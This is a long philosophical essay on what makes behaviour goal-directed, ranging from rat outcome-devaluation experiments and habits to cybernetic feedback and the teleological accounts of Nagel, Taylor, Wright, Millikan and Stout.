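In contingency degradation, the experimenter keeps the food the same but changes whether the animal's action affects its delivery. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical experiment, citing Bernard Balleine and Dickinson. An animal learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then deliver the same pellets whether or not it presses. The animal becomes less likely to press, although it still likes the pellets as much as before. The review concludes that the animal keeps updating an association between the action and its outcome and uses it to choose what to do.

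Contingency degradation shows that the animal's behaviour depends on whether pressing affects the delivery of pellets, as the belief criterion requires. On its own, it is weaker evidence than devaluation that a representation is responsible for this dependence, because the animal experiences the new arrangement while it is free to respond to it. Pellets now arrive while it is grooming or sniffing at a corner, and on the older theory they would strengthen those activities at the expense of pressing.

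### Learning what the food is worth

In several experiments that Balleine and colleagues review, rats that had been ill after eating sucrose did not stop working for it straight away. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and were then made ill with lithium chloride, either immediately or after a delay long enough to prevent an aversion. The rats made ill immediately pressed less in a later test only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test.

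Balleine and Dickinson concluded that devaluation has two steps. The illness forms a hidden connection between the sucrose and the processes that illness activates, and the rat discovers the result only when it next tastes the sucrose and finds it unpleasant. They call this discovery incentive learning. Hunger and thirst work similarly. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press for a food that was new to them. Making them hungry changed how much they pressed in a test without food only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. An experimenter who did not know this might conclude that the rats had no desire for the food, when in fact they hadn't yet learned what it was worth to a hungry rat. Heyes and Dickinson cite a parallel case, in which rats were shifted from hunger to thirst, as a reason for caution about negative results.

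Robert Rescorla's results seemed to contradict this account. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the rewards with illness a single time. The rats then made the response that had earned that reward less often, even though they had not tasted it again.

Balleine and colleagues suspected that the answer depended on how close the response was to the food. In their earlier experiments, the rats had to push a panel to get at the food after pressing the lever. Rats that had not re-tasted the sucrose went on pressing the lever as before but pushed the panel less. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so his rats' lever presses and chain pulls came immediately before the food.

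They tested this by training 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, or the reverse. After one session with sucrose as the reward, half of the rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately, and the other half received it six hours later. Both groups had responded at similar rates in that session, roughly five to seven times a minute on each action. In the next day's test without sucrose, the rats that had been made ill immediately performed the later action less than the others did (*F*(1,14) = 11.9), but the groups did not differ on the earlier action. When the sucrose returned, those rats quickly began to perform both actions less. In a second experiment, all the rats were made ill immediately after training, and half then tasted sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced their performance of the earlier action but not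 the later one.

Balleine and colleagues infer that two processes are at work. A Pavlovian process influences responses close to the food. In this process, cues associated with food attract or repel the animal directly, as the signal attracted the pigeon's pecks. A response further from the food depends on the value the animal has learned by experience. If they are right, a fall in responding after devaluation is not always evidence of a desire. A change in the response further from the food is more convincing evidence, because it occurs only when the rat has had a chance to learn what the outcome is now worth.

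### When training leaves a habit

Rats with only moderate training usually work less for a food once it has been spoiled. After much longer training they often keep working as before, and psychologists then call the behaviour a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes a goal-directed action as one an animal performs with a representation of the goal in memory, and a habit as one it performs without that representation.

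The usual explanation is that the older theory was right about part of learning. Each reward strengthens the connection between the situation and the response. Once that connection is strong enough, the situation produces the response without the outcome playing any further part. The lecture slides give the example of a person who learns to press a green button for chocolate. After enough training, he will probably keep pressing it even when he has eaten too much chocolate to want more.

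The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of training. On some schedules, a rat that presses faster earns proportionately more food, while on others food becomes available only after an interval, so pressing faster makes little difference. Devaluation tends to reduce pressing more on the schedules where faster pressing earns more food. An action seems to stay sensitive to its outcome when the animal keeps experiencing how the two vary together.

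Learning may also be less simple than a goal-directed stage followed by a habitual one. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats trained for 16 sessions pressed less after devaluation, and rats trained for 31 sessions did not, as expected. But rats trained for only two or eight sessions did not press less either, and habit alone does not explain their behavior. When the experimenters offered a familiar lever and an unfamiliar one, the highly trained rats reliably distinguished between them and pressed the familiar one in characteristic bursts, while the rats with little training showed no preference. So an animal can ignore devaluation because its response has become automatic, or because it has not yet learned exactly what produces the food.

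The same distinction applies to the mouse in the maze. Psychologists have long thought that rodents can find food by using a map-like representation of its location (a place strategy) or by repeating a particular turn (a response strategy). *Place vs. Response Learning* explains how to add a devaluation test to a maze. If an animal still runs the maze after its food has been paired with illness, the running counts as habitual. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze* reports that the two strategies differ in how sensitive they are to devaluation. Two mice could therefore make the same left turn and reach the same cheese, and only one would be goal-directed by Dickinson's definition.

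### From the adjustment to the representation

An externalist might accept these results and say that the rat's pressing adjusts to whether it serves the rat's ends, and that this is all he means by having a goal. This seems right as a description of the moderately trained rat, but it doesn't explain how the pressing adjusts. The test without food leaves few possible explanations. No press had ever led to the spoiled food. The lever looked the same to both groups of rats, so a rule of thumb that depends on the present scene, like the one that guides the Portia spider, would have made them behave alike. The difference must come from something each rat retained about a food that was no longer there.

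This is a good argument for an inner state that carries information about the outcome and affects the action. Whether the state *represents* the outcome depends on what else we require of a representation. If a representation must be capable of error, the rats that had not re-tasted the sucrose offer some evidence, because they worked for something they would have found unpleasant as soon as they got it. Their pressing matched the sucrose's past value to them rather than its current value. Their aversion was already in place, and a second taste would only have revealed it. So I think it is too quick to object that the rats had nothing to be wrong about before that taste because a food has no value for a rat apart from how the rat reacts to it.

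The state also doesn't have to resemble a sentence or a picture. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue that a system of associations can capture the psychology of belief and desire, provided that the animal can go from a possible response to the thought of its outcome and then evaluate that outcome. The rats seem to need a connection from the lever to the food and another from the food to its value. Calling these a belief and a desire doesn't add another cause to the mechanism. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) similarly argues that we attribute thoughts to animals to explain what they do, but it doesn't follow that the thoughts cause events that have no physical causes. He also warns that we cannot interpret a single episode, but the devaluation experiments compare behaviour across a range of conditions.

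It is much riskier to infer from a failed test that an animal has no goal. The rat may not have re-tasted the food, or may have had too little training. Even a real habit has some connection with its outcome, because the response would not have become habitual if it had not led to food. The lecture slides conclude that a habit can be directed to an outcome through this history, with no intention that specifies the outcome. A highly trained rat that presses for spoiled pellets fails Dickinson's definition, but an externalist can still say that it presses for the sake of food. (Butterfill, too, counts rats as acting purposively, though he thinks they are never aware of their reasons.)

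El-Gaby and colleagues, in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, described brain cells in mice that track progress toward a goal. We would expect to find such cells if mice keep track of where they are in a task. A cell that is active halfway to a reward shows an observer how far the mouse has come, but it may not specify what the mouse is heading for or how much the mouse wants it. To show that this activity is part of a goal-representation, researchers would also need evidence that it helps to steer the mouse, and that the steering changes when the reward loses its value.

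### Does psychology need goals?

Hommel doubts that we should take inner goals for granted even in people. He thinks psychologists often see behaviour that looks goal-directed, infer a goal in the agent's head, and then use that goal to explain the behaviour, which is circular. In a study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched a film of moving geometric shapes described the shapes as having motives. Valentino Braitenberg imagined vehicles made of a few connected parts whose responses to a light would look to us like preferences and emotions. Hommel takes these cases to show that it is an empirical question whether anything in an agent corresponds to the goal we see in its behaviour.

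He nevertheless finds three reasons to keep part of the concept. First, people seem to anticipate the effects of their actions. When a movement will bring up a picture of a face or a house, brain areas that respond to faces or houses become active before the movement. Second, people react when what happens differs from what they expected, for instance by slowing down after pressing the wrong key. Third, they can behave differently in the same situation, which suggests that something besides the situation guides them.

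The evidence about anticipation does not establish that anticipating an outcome helps cause the action. Hommel admits that the early brain activity could be a by-product with no role in causing the movement. He also points out that a response driven entirely by a stimulus could still come with an expectation of its result and a check on whether the result occurred. The devaluation experiments provide stronger evidence because they change the value of the outcome and test whether this affects the action.

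In Hommel's own theory, the brain stores each action together with its sensory effects, and several criteria compete to select among these stored actions. Some criteria come from hunger or thirst, others from a need for company or achievement, and others from an instruction that someone has just given. The resulting behavior is a compromise and need not be coherent. This theory keeps representations of outcomes but drops the idea that a single dedicated item in the head is *the* goal. It therefore conflicts with the strongest internalism only if that view requires such an item. Dickinson's definition doesn't require one, since it already uses two representations, one of the link between action and outcome and one of the outcome's value.

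### Anger without a single aim

Some emotional actions may lack even this much unity. When people kick a door that won't shut, or gouge out the eyes in a portrait of someone they hate, they act intentionally, but Rosalind Hursthouse argued that they do not act for a reason. Some philosophers have since argued that such actions can also lack a goal. They say a goal determines both which behaviour the agent selects, because the agent takes that behaviour to bring the outcome closer, and when the agent is satisfied and can stop. In anger, there may be no single outcome that determines both. Anger prompts a person to act against whoever seems to be in the way, but an apology from somebody else might be what would calm him.

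Experiments on displaced aggression provide an example. Psychologists provoked some participants by giving them difficult anagrams, playing jarring music and interrupting them in a frustrated voice. An assistant who had no part in the provocation then made reading mistakes and politely told some of them that their performance was below average. Participants later evaluated the assistant, believing it would affect her chances of an internship. Only those who had experienced both the provocation and the assistant's small offences evaluated her harshly. It is hard to say what they hoped to achieve. If they had wanted to punish bad reading, the participants who were not already angry should have evaluated her harshly too.

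Michael Smith, who defends explanations by belief and desire, would say that the anger gave these participants a desire to do what they did. His opponents object that he can attribute a fitting desire after any behaviour, so no behaviour could count against his view. A better reply might be that the participants had the goal of acting against the person in front of them. The opponents answer that this is only a sub-goal, like placing one's foot on a particular stone during a walk, because it does not explain what would end the anger. But a person can achieve what he set out to do and remain angry. The argument seems to show that an *episode* of anger may have no single represented aim, but it is less convincing as a case that the angry person's individual actions have none.

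Scarantino and Nielsen, in *voodoo dolls and angry lions*, argue instead that displaced emotional actions do have goals, but ones redirected from those of the emotion that caused them. *Emotional actions* finds a stalemate in the wider debate between those who explain such actions by beliefs and desires and those who appeal to special features of emotions.

The rats in the devaluation experiments show a similar split, though without any anger. Those that had been ill but had not re-tasted the sucrose kept pressing the lever that earned it, yet were slower to push the panel and collect it. Separate processes controlled working for the sucrose and approaching it. An observer who assumed a single representation of the goal, with a single value attached, would have trouble saying whether these rats wanted the sucrose.

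## Persistent behaviour and Wright's account of acting for the sake of an end

Experimenters spoil a rat's food to find out what the rat retains about it. Another tradition, which began in engineering, holds that we can recognise goal-directed behaviour without knowing what the agent retains, by looking at how the behaviour responds to its surroundings. Its founding paper, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), proposed studying any object, living or not, by looking only at how it changes its surroundings and how they change it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

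### Feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. They admit that this wording is vague and clarify it with examples. Engineers design a roulette wheel specifically to move without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its hands are not moving towards any final condition. A soldier can aim a gun at a target or fire it at random, so hitting a target is not intrinsic to how the gun works. Unlike these, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism steers itself to the target.

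The torpedo steers towards its target by negative feedback. At each moment, the difference between the torpedo's state and the one that would bring it to the target controls what it does next, and signals from the target restrain any movement that would overshoot. A household thermostat works similarly. When the room gets too cold, a metal strip bends and closes a circuit, which turns the heating on. As the room warms up, the strip bends back and the heating goes off. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that feedback controls in this way.

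If its feedback is badly damped, a machine that steers toward a moving light may turn too far, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot by even more, and eventually miss the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The researchers suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. They could form this hypothesis from the comparison without settling what a purpose is.

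Some of the behaviour that Rosenblueth and colleagues call purposeful does not fit their negative feedback model so well. A snake may strike at a frog so fast that no signal from the frog could correct the movement once it has begun. They classify the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two statements are consistent only if a signal before the movement is enough to meet that requirement, and then it is hard to see what the feedback corrects.

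Rosenblueth and colleagues identify prediction by outward behaviour. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba merely follows whatever it is reacting to. But Rosenblueth and colleagues also expect an animal's internal organisation to limit how much it can predict. They remark that a machine that predicts the path of a light needs a structure that can interpret what it receives, as well as sensitivity to light.

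They decline to say why purposeful behaviour occurs. Purposefulness as they define it is "quite independent of causality, initial or final", and they recommend studying purposes without addressing problems about causes. This avoids any suggestion that the future acts on the past. But when we say that the mouse turned left *because* it was after the cheese, we seem to be explaining why it turned.

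### Persistence and plasticity

Later writers tried to describe the pattern without using words like "goal" and "purpose". The best known are the philosophers R. B. Braithwaite, in 1953, and Ernest Nagel, in 1961. They relied on two features, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if, within a certain range, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. These definitions mention only causes and effects, so they do not explain goals in terms of goals, and we can usually test whether a system satisfies them.

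Tugby gives the example of a falcon. Placed anywhere in a grassy field, it will make its way to any prey nearby, and it adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something gets in the way. Nagel's example was human blood, which the kidneys help keep at about 90 per cent water. These theorists' definitions of goal-directedness don't refer to how the falcon or the kidneys came about. They treat it, as Tugby puts it, as a "here-and-now" property that a system has because of its organisation. They think a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In a later paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people, against its designer's intentions.

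A thermostat set to 20 degrees passes both tests. The room reaches 20 degrees whether it starts at 12 or at 17, and if someone opens a window, the heating runs longer. Most defenders of this approach accept that the thermostat is goal-directed. But a marble in a bowl seems to pass as well. If we release it anywhere inside the bowl, it comes to rest at the bottom, and if we push it up the side, it rolls back. Yet hardly anyone thinks that it rolls in order to reach the bottom.

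Nagel agreed that the marble should not count as goal-directed. Following Gerd Sommerhoff, he added a condition called orthogonality, meant to exclude processes that simply result from a physical law. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure, but roughly, it requires that the quantities a goal-directed system coordinates be able to vary independently of each other. A boiler can be on or off at any room temperature until a thermostat links the two, whereas the marble's position in the bowl fixes the force that returns it. But once someone has installed the thermostat, the temperature fixes the state of the boiler, also by physical law. To count the thermostat but not the marble, we have to treat the wiring as something added to the laws of nature and the curve of the bowl as part of the background. It is not obvious what justifies this, apart from our already thinking that the thermostat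 is goal-directed and the marble isn't.

There is also less agreement about the examples than these writers assumed. Rosenblueth and colleagues were sure that a clock's movement has no goal, but according to Nagel's criticism, Mayr wanted to count a clock's workings as goal-directed. Nagel also thought the knee reflex was clearly not goal-directed, even though it is programmed in Mayr's sense. Okasha doubts that these writers were entitled to treat such judgements as data about an objective natural kind, partly because biologists seldom use the term "goal-directed" in their general literature.

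The same pattern of behaviour may also fit several goals. A mouse that reaches the cheese by various routes also reaches the corner where the cheese lies. We can distinguish these two goals by moving the cheese, but goals are harder to distinguish when the animal is only waiting. Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its crouching is consistent with its being after either a mouse or a bird. Tugby says the obvious remedy is to consider what the cat *would* have done if a mouse had appeared, but he argues that the most obvious definitions of this kind either face counterexamples or become empty. He explores the possibility that goal-directedness is a genuine power of certain systems that we cannot reduce to anything else.

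### Taylor and what the end requires

Persistence and plasticity show that behaviour reliably reaches an outcome, but they don't show whether it occurs because of its connection with that outcome. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the philosopher Charles Taylor argued that when we explain behaviour by a goal, we claim that it occurs because it is required for that goal. On his view, the mouse turns left because, given where the walls and the cheese are, it must turn left to reach the cheese.

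This makes the explanation a testable causal claim. An experimenter can tell from the maze alone, without watching the mouse, that a left turn is required. If the experimenter then rearranges the maze so that a right turn is required, Taylor's explanation implies that the mouse will turn right, at least once it has had a chance to discover the change.

A law connecting the smell of cheese with turns could explain the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. As with Bennett's thermostat, the goal seems to add nothing to the explanation if one such law covers everything the mouse does. If no single law does, Taylor's explanation describes a regularity that a list of separate laws would leave out.

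The word "required" is too strong, however. If two corridors lead to the cheese, the mouse does not have to take the left one, but it may still do so in order to reach the cheese. People also do things for the sake of ends they could have achieved more easily.

### Wright's formula

Larry Wright kept Taylor's "because" and replaced "required" with something weaker. He set out his account in a 1972 paper, "Explanation and Teleology", and in the book *Teleological Explanations* (1976). An agent does B for the sake of G when:

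1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, points out that the second condition involves an unusual kind of cause. Ordinarily, one event or state causes another, but here one of the causes of B is the fact that B and G are causally connected. Wright called this kind of causal history a consequence-etiology, "etiology" being an old word for the study of causes.

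The formula does not require G to cause anything, or even to happen. The tendency exists before the mouse turns, so nothing has to act backwards in time.

Suppose that left turns lead to the cheese and that the mouse has learned to make them because they do. Both of Wright's conditions hold, so the mouse turns left for the sake of reaching the cheese. If a noise startles the mouse into turning left, only the first condition holds, because the turn still leads to the cheese but that isn't why the mouse makes it. The same is true when the mouse runs through dry leaves and we take G to be making a noise, since the noise isn't why the mouse runs.

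The marble fails for the same reason. Rolling down the side tends to bring it to the bottom of the bowl, but it rolls because the surface slopes where the marble is now. If we cut a hole halfway down, a marble at the rim will no longer reach the bottom, but it will start to roll as before. Where the rolling leads makes no difference to whether it begins, so Wright's formula excludes the marble without anything like Nagel's extra condition.

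The same test gives a less expected result for the thermostat. If we cut the wire to the boiler, the strip still bends in the cold and closes the circuit, even though this no longer warms the room. Considered on its own, the thermostat is rather like the marble, but manufacturers put such strips in thermostats because they help to keep rooms at the right temperature. The switching therefore has a consequence-etiology, but only through the designers, whom Nagel and the others wanted to leave out. If a thermostat came together by accident and worked equally well, Nagel and the others could still call it goal-directed, whereas on Wright's account its switching would not be for the sake of anything.

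This raises a question about the mouse. If someone moved the cheese last night, the mouse will probably still turn left this morning. Its first turn is no more sensitive to where left turns lead *today* than the strip is to whether the wire is intact. It is sensitive to where they led during training, and if they keep leading nowhere, the mouse will eventually stop making them. So the "because" in Wright's formula seems to apply to a run of behaviour over time more easily than to a single turn. (Stout gives the word a different sense, on which an action results from a process that adapts its results to whatever is practically rational.)

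### Nissen's criticism

Wright thought that human action has a consequence-etiology, and that we extend teleological descriptions metaphorically from human action to animal behaviour. He held that the extended descriptions no longer refer to purpose but still refer to consequence-etiology. Nissen (1983), in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, denies that intentional human action has a consequence-etiology, so the metaphor has none to carry over. He also thinks that the evidence is against Wright's claim that the reference to purpose is lost, and that Wright's formula does not remove the threat of reverse causation for nonhuman behaviour.

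Some human actions don't fit Wright's account. Suppose a burglar guesses that the combination of a safe is 4711, dials it, and happens to be right. He dials the number in order to open the safe, and dialling it does tend to open the safe. But he would have dialled the same number if the combination had been different, so he does not dial it because it opens the safe. As Davidson would say, he dials it because he wants to open the safe and believes that this number will do it.

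A defender of Wright can reply that lucky guesses are unusual. Suppose a woman takes an unfamiliar path because a map shows that it leads to the station. The path's leading there explains what is on the map, which explains her belief, which explains why she takes the path. So she does take it because it leads to the station, and her belief is part of that explanation. Beliefs would then be one way for a tendency to affect behaviour, alongside learning and evolution. The burglar's dialling of 4711 lacks this kind of history, but his *trying a number* may have it, since he may have learned that this is how people open safes. This reply helps only up to a point, because we wanted to know why he dialled 4711 and the formula now explains only why he dialled some number.

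The objection about metaphor is less serious. Even if Wright was wrong about how we came to apply "in order to" to mice, he could still be right about what makes it true that a mouse turns left in order to reach the cheese. Nissen also objects that the formula cannot account for certain behaviour directed at impossible goals. Such behaviour fails the formula's first condition, since nothing tends to bring about what cannot happen.

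### Consequences that sustain behaviour by accident

Other critics think that Wright's formula is too broad. In Koons's example, ice in a rock crevice keeps the crevice open, and the ice stays there because the crevice is open. Similarly, fast water in a channel prevents silt from settling, and the water keeps flowing fast because there is no silt. In both cases a thing persists because of what it tends to bring about, but we would not say that the ice is there in order to keep the crevice open. Koons notes that any stable feedback loop in inanimate nature will satisfy the formula.

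Human behaviour can sustain itself in the same way. Suppose a man who cannot sleep paces. The pacing keeps him awake, and he goes on pacing because he is awake. By Wright's formula, he paces for the sake of staying awake, although he would rather be asleep.

Alvin Plantinga imagines a Nazi-like regime that introduces a mutation into a minority it hates. The mutation leaves carriers nearly blind and makes it painful for them to try to see. The regime then gradually eliminates the members of the minority who lack the mutation. The mutated gene becomes common because it damages sight, but it seems odd to say that damaging sight is its function.

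Woodfield's remedy was to add that the effect must contribute to the organism's well-being. This excludes the ice, which has no well-being, and the gene, which harms the people who carry it. Bedau distinguished several ways of adding such a condition. One requires that the effect be good and also explain why the thing is there. A more demanding one requires that the effect's being good be part of the explanation. Koons argues that merely adding a condition about welfare would leave a verbal dispute about the word "function", and he develops a version of the more demanding requirement. On his version, the effects that satisfy Wright's formula for a kind of thing must form a mostly harmonious system, in which many assist one another and few interfere. This harmony must also help to explain why things of that kind exist. The human body has such a system, unlike the ice.

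These remedies are more plausible for functions than for goals. A mouse may work hard to reach poisoned cheese, and a smoker may cross town at midnight for cigarettes, though neither benefits from getting them. It might be better to combine Wright's formula with plasticity. If pacing stopped keeping the man awake, he would not start drinking coffee or splashing his face with cold water. If he did, we would suspect that he was trying to stay awake after all. Likewise, nothing would replace the ice if it stopped holding the crevice open. But when left turns stop leading to the cheese, the mouse eventually tries something else, and it keeps doing whatever works. Plantinga's example also involves plasticity, since the regime would presumably have chosen a different mutation if this one had left people's sight intact. But that plasticity belongs to the regime, which does have the goal of damaging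 people's sight.

### Millikan's history of selection

Ruth Millikan argues that the "because" in Wright's formula makes sense only if it refers to the past. She would amend the second condition to require that this instance of B occurs because *past* instances of B tended to bring about G. Wright explicitly rejected the amendment. Millikan replied that he had not explained how the truth of a proposition about the present case could cause something else to be true now.

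Koons takes Wright's side. He says that the tendency of Bs to bring about Gs is a timeless fact about how the world works, not a fact about the present case, and that such facts can help causally explain present conditions. This is more convincing for some tendencies than for others. Perhaps it is a timeless fact that cheese nourishes mice. But left turns in a particular maze lead to cheese only because an experimenter put some there, and this can affect the mouse only through something it perceives or through what happened when it turned left before. For a mouse that has learned its way, Millikan's amendment seems right. It also avoids reverse causation, since the earlier successes come before the turn they explain.

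Millikan used the same idea in a theory of biological functions. On her theory, an animal's eyes have the function of registering certain kinds of information because its ancestors' eyes did so, and this helped those ancestors to reproduce. The theory applies less directly to the mouse's turn, since none of the mouse's ancestors was ever in this maze. A capacity to repeat whatever had led to food helped them to reproduce, and the mouse's training has given that capacity a particular turn to repeat. We can also regard the training itself as a kind of selection, in which the results of the mouse's responses determine which responses persist. The training of an artificial neural network can be compared to selection in the same way.

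Koons objects that on Millikan's theory a useful new trait has no function when it first appears, because it has not yet helped anything to reproduce. If he designs a widget that works exactly as he intended, it has no function until its success leads to copies. He also complains that on this theory functions can never be lost, so the sightless eyes of cave fish still have the function of seeing. Millikan's defenders could avoid this result by counting only recent selection. The problem of new traits is harder to avoid as long as functions depend on past selection, and John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed a forward-looking theory instead.

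A better-known objection involves a creature with no past. Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and turning it, by coincidence, into an exact physical replica of himself. Suppose lightning produces a replica of the trained mouse at the junction of the maze. It turns left, climbs over a barrier and eats the cheese, just as the original would have done. But it has no ancestors, and it has never before reached cheese by turning left. On Millikan's theory, none of its parts has a function, and by her version of Wright's formula, it doesn't turn left for the sake of the cheese. Anyone who watched it would find this hard to believe. Braithwaite's and Nagel's accounts avoid this difficulty, because the replica's behaviour is as plastic and persistent as the original's.

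Millikan accepts that an accidental double would have no functions, beliefs or intentions. She is offering a theory of what these things are, and she doesn't think it has to agree with our judgements about imaginary cases. This dependence on history is easier to accept for money than for goals. A perfect copy of a banknote that came together by chance would not be money, even if every shop accepted it, because whether a note is money depends on who issued it. But what the replica will do if we block the corridor depends on how it is now, and that is much of what we want to know when we ask whether it is after the cheese. The replica will also soon acquire a history. After it has found cheese on the left a few times, these successes may help explain why it turns left again. But it would be strange if its fifth turn had a goal and its first, which looked just the same, had none.

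If the replica is to have goals from the start, they must depend on its present condition. Koons says that his account depends only on a system's present internal organisation and on general facts about causality and chance. Yet his definition also depends on what explains the existence of things of that kind, and the replica came to exist by accident. He might say that its organisation explains why it *continues* to exist. Barandiaran and Rama rely on this idea directly in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, where they base the norms that make error possible on the way an autonomous system maintains itself, not on its evolutionary past. The replica would start to maintain itself as soon as it appeared.

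### Describing goal-directedness before explaining it

Many of these theories try to define goal-directedness by what produces it. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) think we should describe the phenomenon before looking for its causes. They complain that writers use "goal-directed" and "having a goal" interchangeably, which suggests that an organism must have a goal for its behaviour to be directed. A bird that builds a nest may be following a fixed sequence of behaviours, responding to local features of the half-built nest, or drawing on memory and learning. Philosophers who insist that only one of these mechanisms would make nest-building goal-directed prejudge what biologists are trying to find out.

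Mayr's definition, which requires a program, and any definition that requires something like beliefs and desires are open to this criticism. Wright's definition is less open to it. It concerns why the behaviour occurs, but does not specify whether the explanation involves learning, natural selection, design or thought.

Hill and colleagues start from the fact that goal-directed behaviour can go well or badly. It has to occur when the organism needs it and only then, and it must be neither too weak nor too strong. They choose blood clotting as an example because nobody thinks it involves beliefs or desires. Clotting prevents dangerous blood loss. It can go wrong by failing to start after an injury, or by starting without one and blocking an artery.

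Platelets, the cells that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids repeated several times on the protein collagen, which becomes exposed when a blood vessel is damaged. They have no receptors for the injury itself. Hill and colleagues call the amino acid sequence a marker, meaning a physical entity that indicates something in the environment that may call for action. Markers can also end an action. An animal stops eating partly because its stomach has stretched. Food takes hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that kept eating until they had enough would eat far too much. The torpedo receives signals from the target itself, whereas a stretched stomach is only a sign that nourishment is on its way. An organism that relies on signs can be misled. For example, platelets will respond as though there had been an injury if a fatty deposit in an artery exposes the same amino acids.

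Some behaviour does suggest something about what is inside the animal. A bird has to finish its nest before it can find out whether chicks will survive in it. So if it corrects mistakes as it builds, Hill and colleagues argue, it must correct them by some internal standard. The evidence is better for song. Young male zebra finches learn a song from their fathers and practise it thousands of times, and certain neurons that release dopamine are more active when an attempt comes closer to the father's version. The bird does seem to measure its performance against something inside it. Clotting is also goal-directed on this description, but the platelets show no sign of anything similar.

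We can call something a mistake only if we know what the behaviour was supposed to achieve. Hill and colleagues begin with goals that they expect everyone to accept, such as getting enough food and avoiding predators. A case that Matthen and Levy raised against Nagel shows how much depends on this starting point. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells, and they argued that Nagel would have to accept destroying the body as the goal of the attack. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents, and that the attack is misdirected because the immune system cannot distinguish the markers on the body's cells from those on an infection. This seems right, but we could not learn it from the pattern of the attack, which might be just as persistent if the body were its proper target. Wright and Millikan can give a reason for saying that the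 goal is to destroy infections. Immune systems respond to such markers because doing so has destroyed infections in the past, not because it has destroyed the bodies they belong to.

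## Stout's view that actions happen because they should

Unlike Millikan, who explains what behaviour is for by its past successes, Stout explains action by what is worth doing now. In his 1991 thesis and in *Things that happen because they should* (1996), he argues that an action comes from a causal process that adapts its results to whatever is "objectively practically rational", meaning whatever there is in fact good reason to do. On his view, when a woman walks to the shop for milk, the fact that this is the way to get milk can explain her walk directly.

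Stout takes three claims from Aristotle: a teleological explanation explains something by what justifies it, some of these explanations cite facts outside anyone's mind, and teleological explanations are causal. Together, they imply that value has a causal role in nature, since something can happen because it is worth doing. Most philosophers avoid this conclusion by rejecting one of the claims. Stout accepts the conclusion and tries to show that it isn't mysterious.

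Stout agrees with Taylor and Wright that external facts can explain behaviour, but he thinks their accounts are too weak. Suppose dirty dishes are a health hazard, and this so upsets another person that he threatens to kill me unless I wash them. I wash them to stay alive. The hazard both justifies and causes my washing the dishes, but I don't wash them to avoid the hazard.

Stout also uses Woodfield's example of a U-shaped tube with more water in one arm than in the other. The higher level falls, which tends to even out the levels, and Stout thinks Wright would have to say that it falls for the sake of evening them out. This seems unfair to Wright, since the water, like the marble in the bowl, would start to move the same way even if its movement no longer led to that result. Stout's own diagnosis is more useful, namely that a means has to be a separate process from the one it serves, but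 the water's falling under gravity just is the levelling. Nothing in the tube responds to whether this would be a good way to level the water.

### Causal processes

The example of the dishes shows that a reason has to cause an action through the right kind of process, so Stout begins with what a process is. David Hume argued that however closely we look at a cause and its effect, we never observe a connection between them. Stout thinks this would follow if we could identify only momentary snapshots of the world, and he takes that consequence as a reason to think we can also identify processes, such as the spreading of a fire.

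A process is more than a series of events. When a ball rolls down a groove, we could list the events of its passing each point, but its arrival at the bottom is one of those events, so the series doesn't explain it. The ball arrives because the ball and groove work as they do, and we can identify this process before the ball reaches the bottom. We can also tell that a fire is spreading if part of a stretch of flammable material is alight and there is plenty of oxygen. More of the material will then catch fire unless something interferes. If a storm puts the fire out, it is still true that the fire was spreading.

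To explain an event, we also need a way of working out what the process should produce, which Stout calls a "theoretical method". It might be a physical theory, a historical narrative or even a metaphor. Suppose lightning sets fire to a piece of paper just before a match held under it would have. A story about the match and one about the lightning would make the burning equally intelligible, but only the lightning story describes the process that produced it. A method represents a mechanism if its results match those of the mechanism in every circumstance where both work properly.

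We can understand an event without understanding the machinery behind it. Suppose a computer adds whatever numbers we type in. It prints "8" because someone typed "3" and "5", and a person who knows this understands why it printed "8" even if they know no electronics. The circuits would explain why the computer adds, which is a separate question.

### Practical reasoning as a description of how something works

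In a teleological explanation, the theoretical method is practical reasoning, which starts with an end worth achieving, identifies what would bring it about, and concludes that this should be done. Stout holds that if a mechanism produces whatever should be done according to this reasoning, and keeps doing so as circumstances change, its activity is purposeful.

Suppose I want a friend to get a letter. I post it, but if he had no postal address, I would ask someone to take it to him. The mechanism that determines what I do has to be sensitive to whether posting the letter would work, even though it doesn't contain the postal service.

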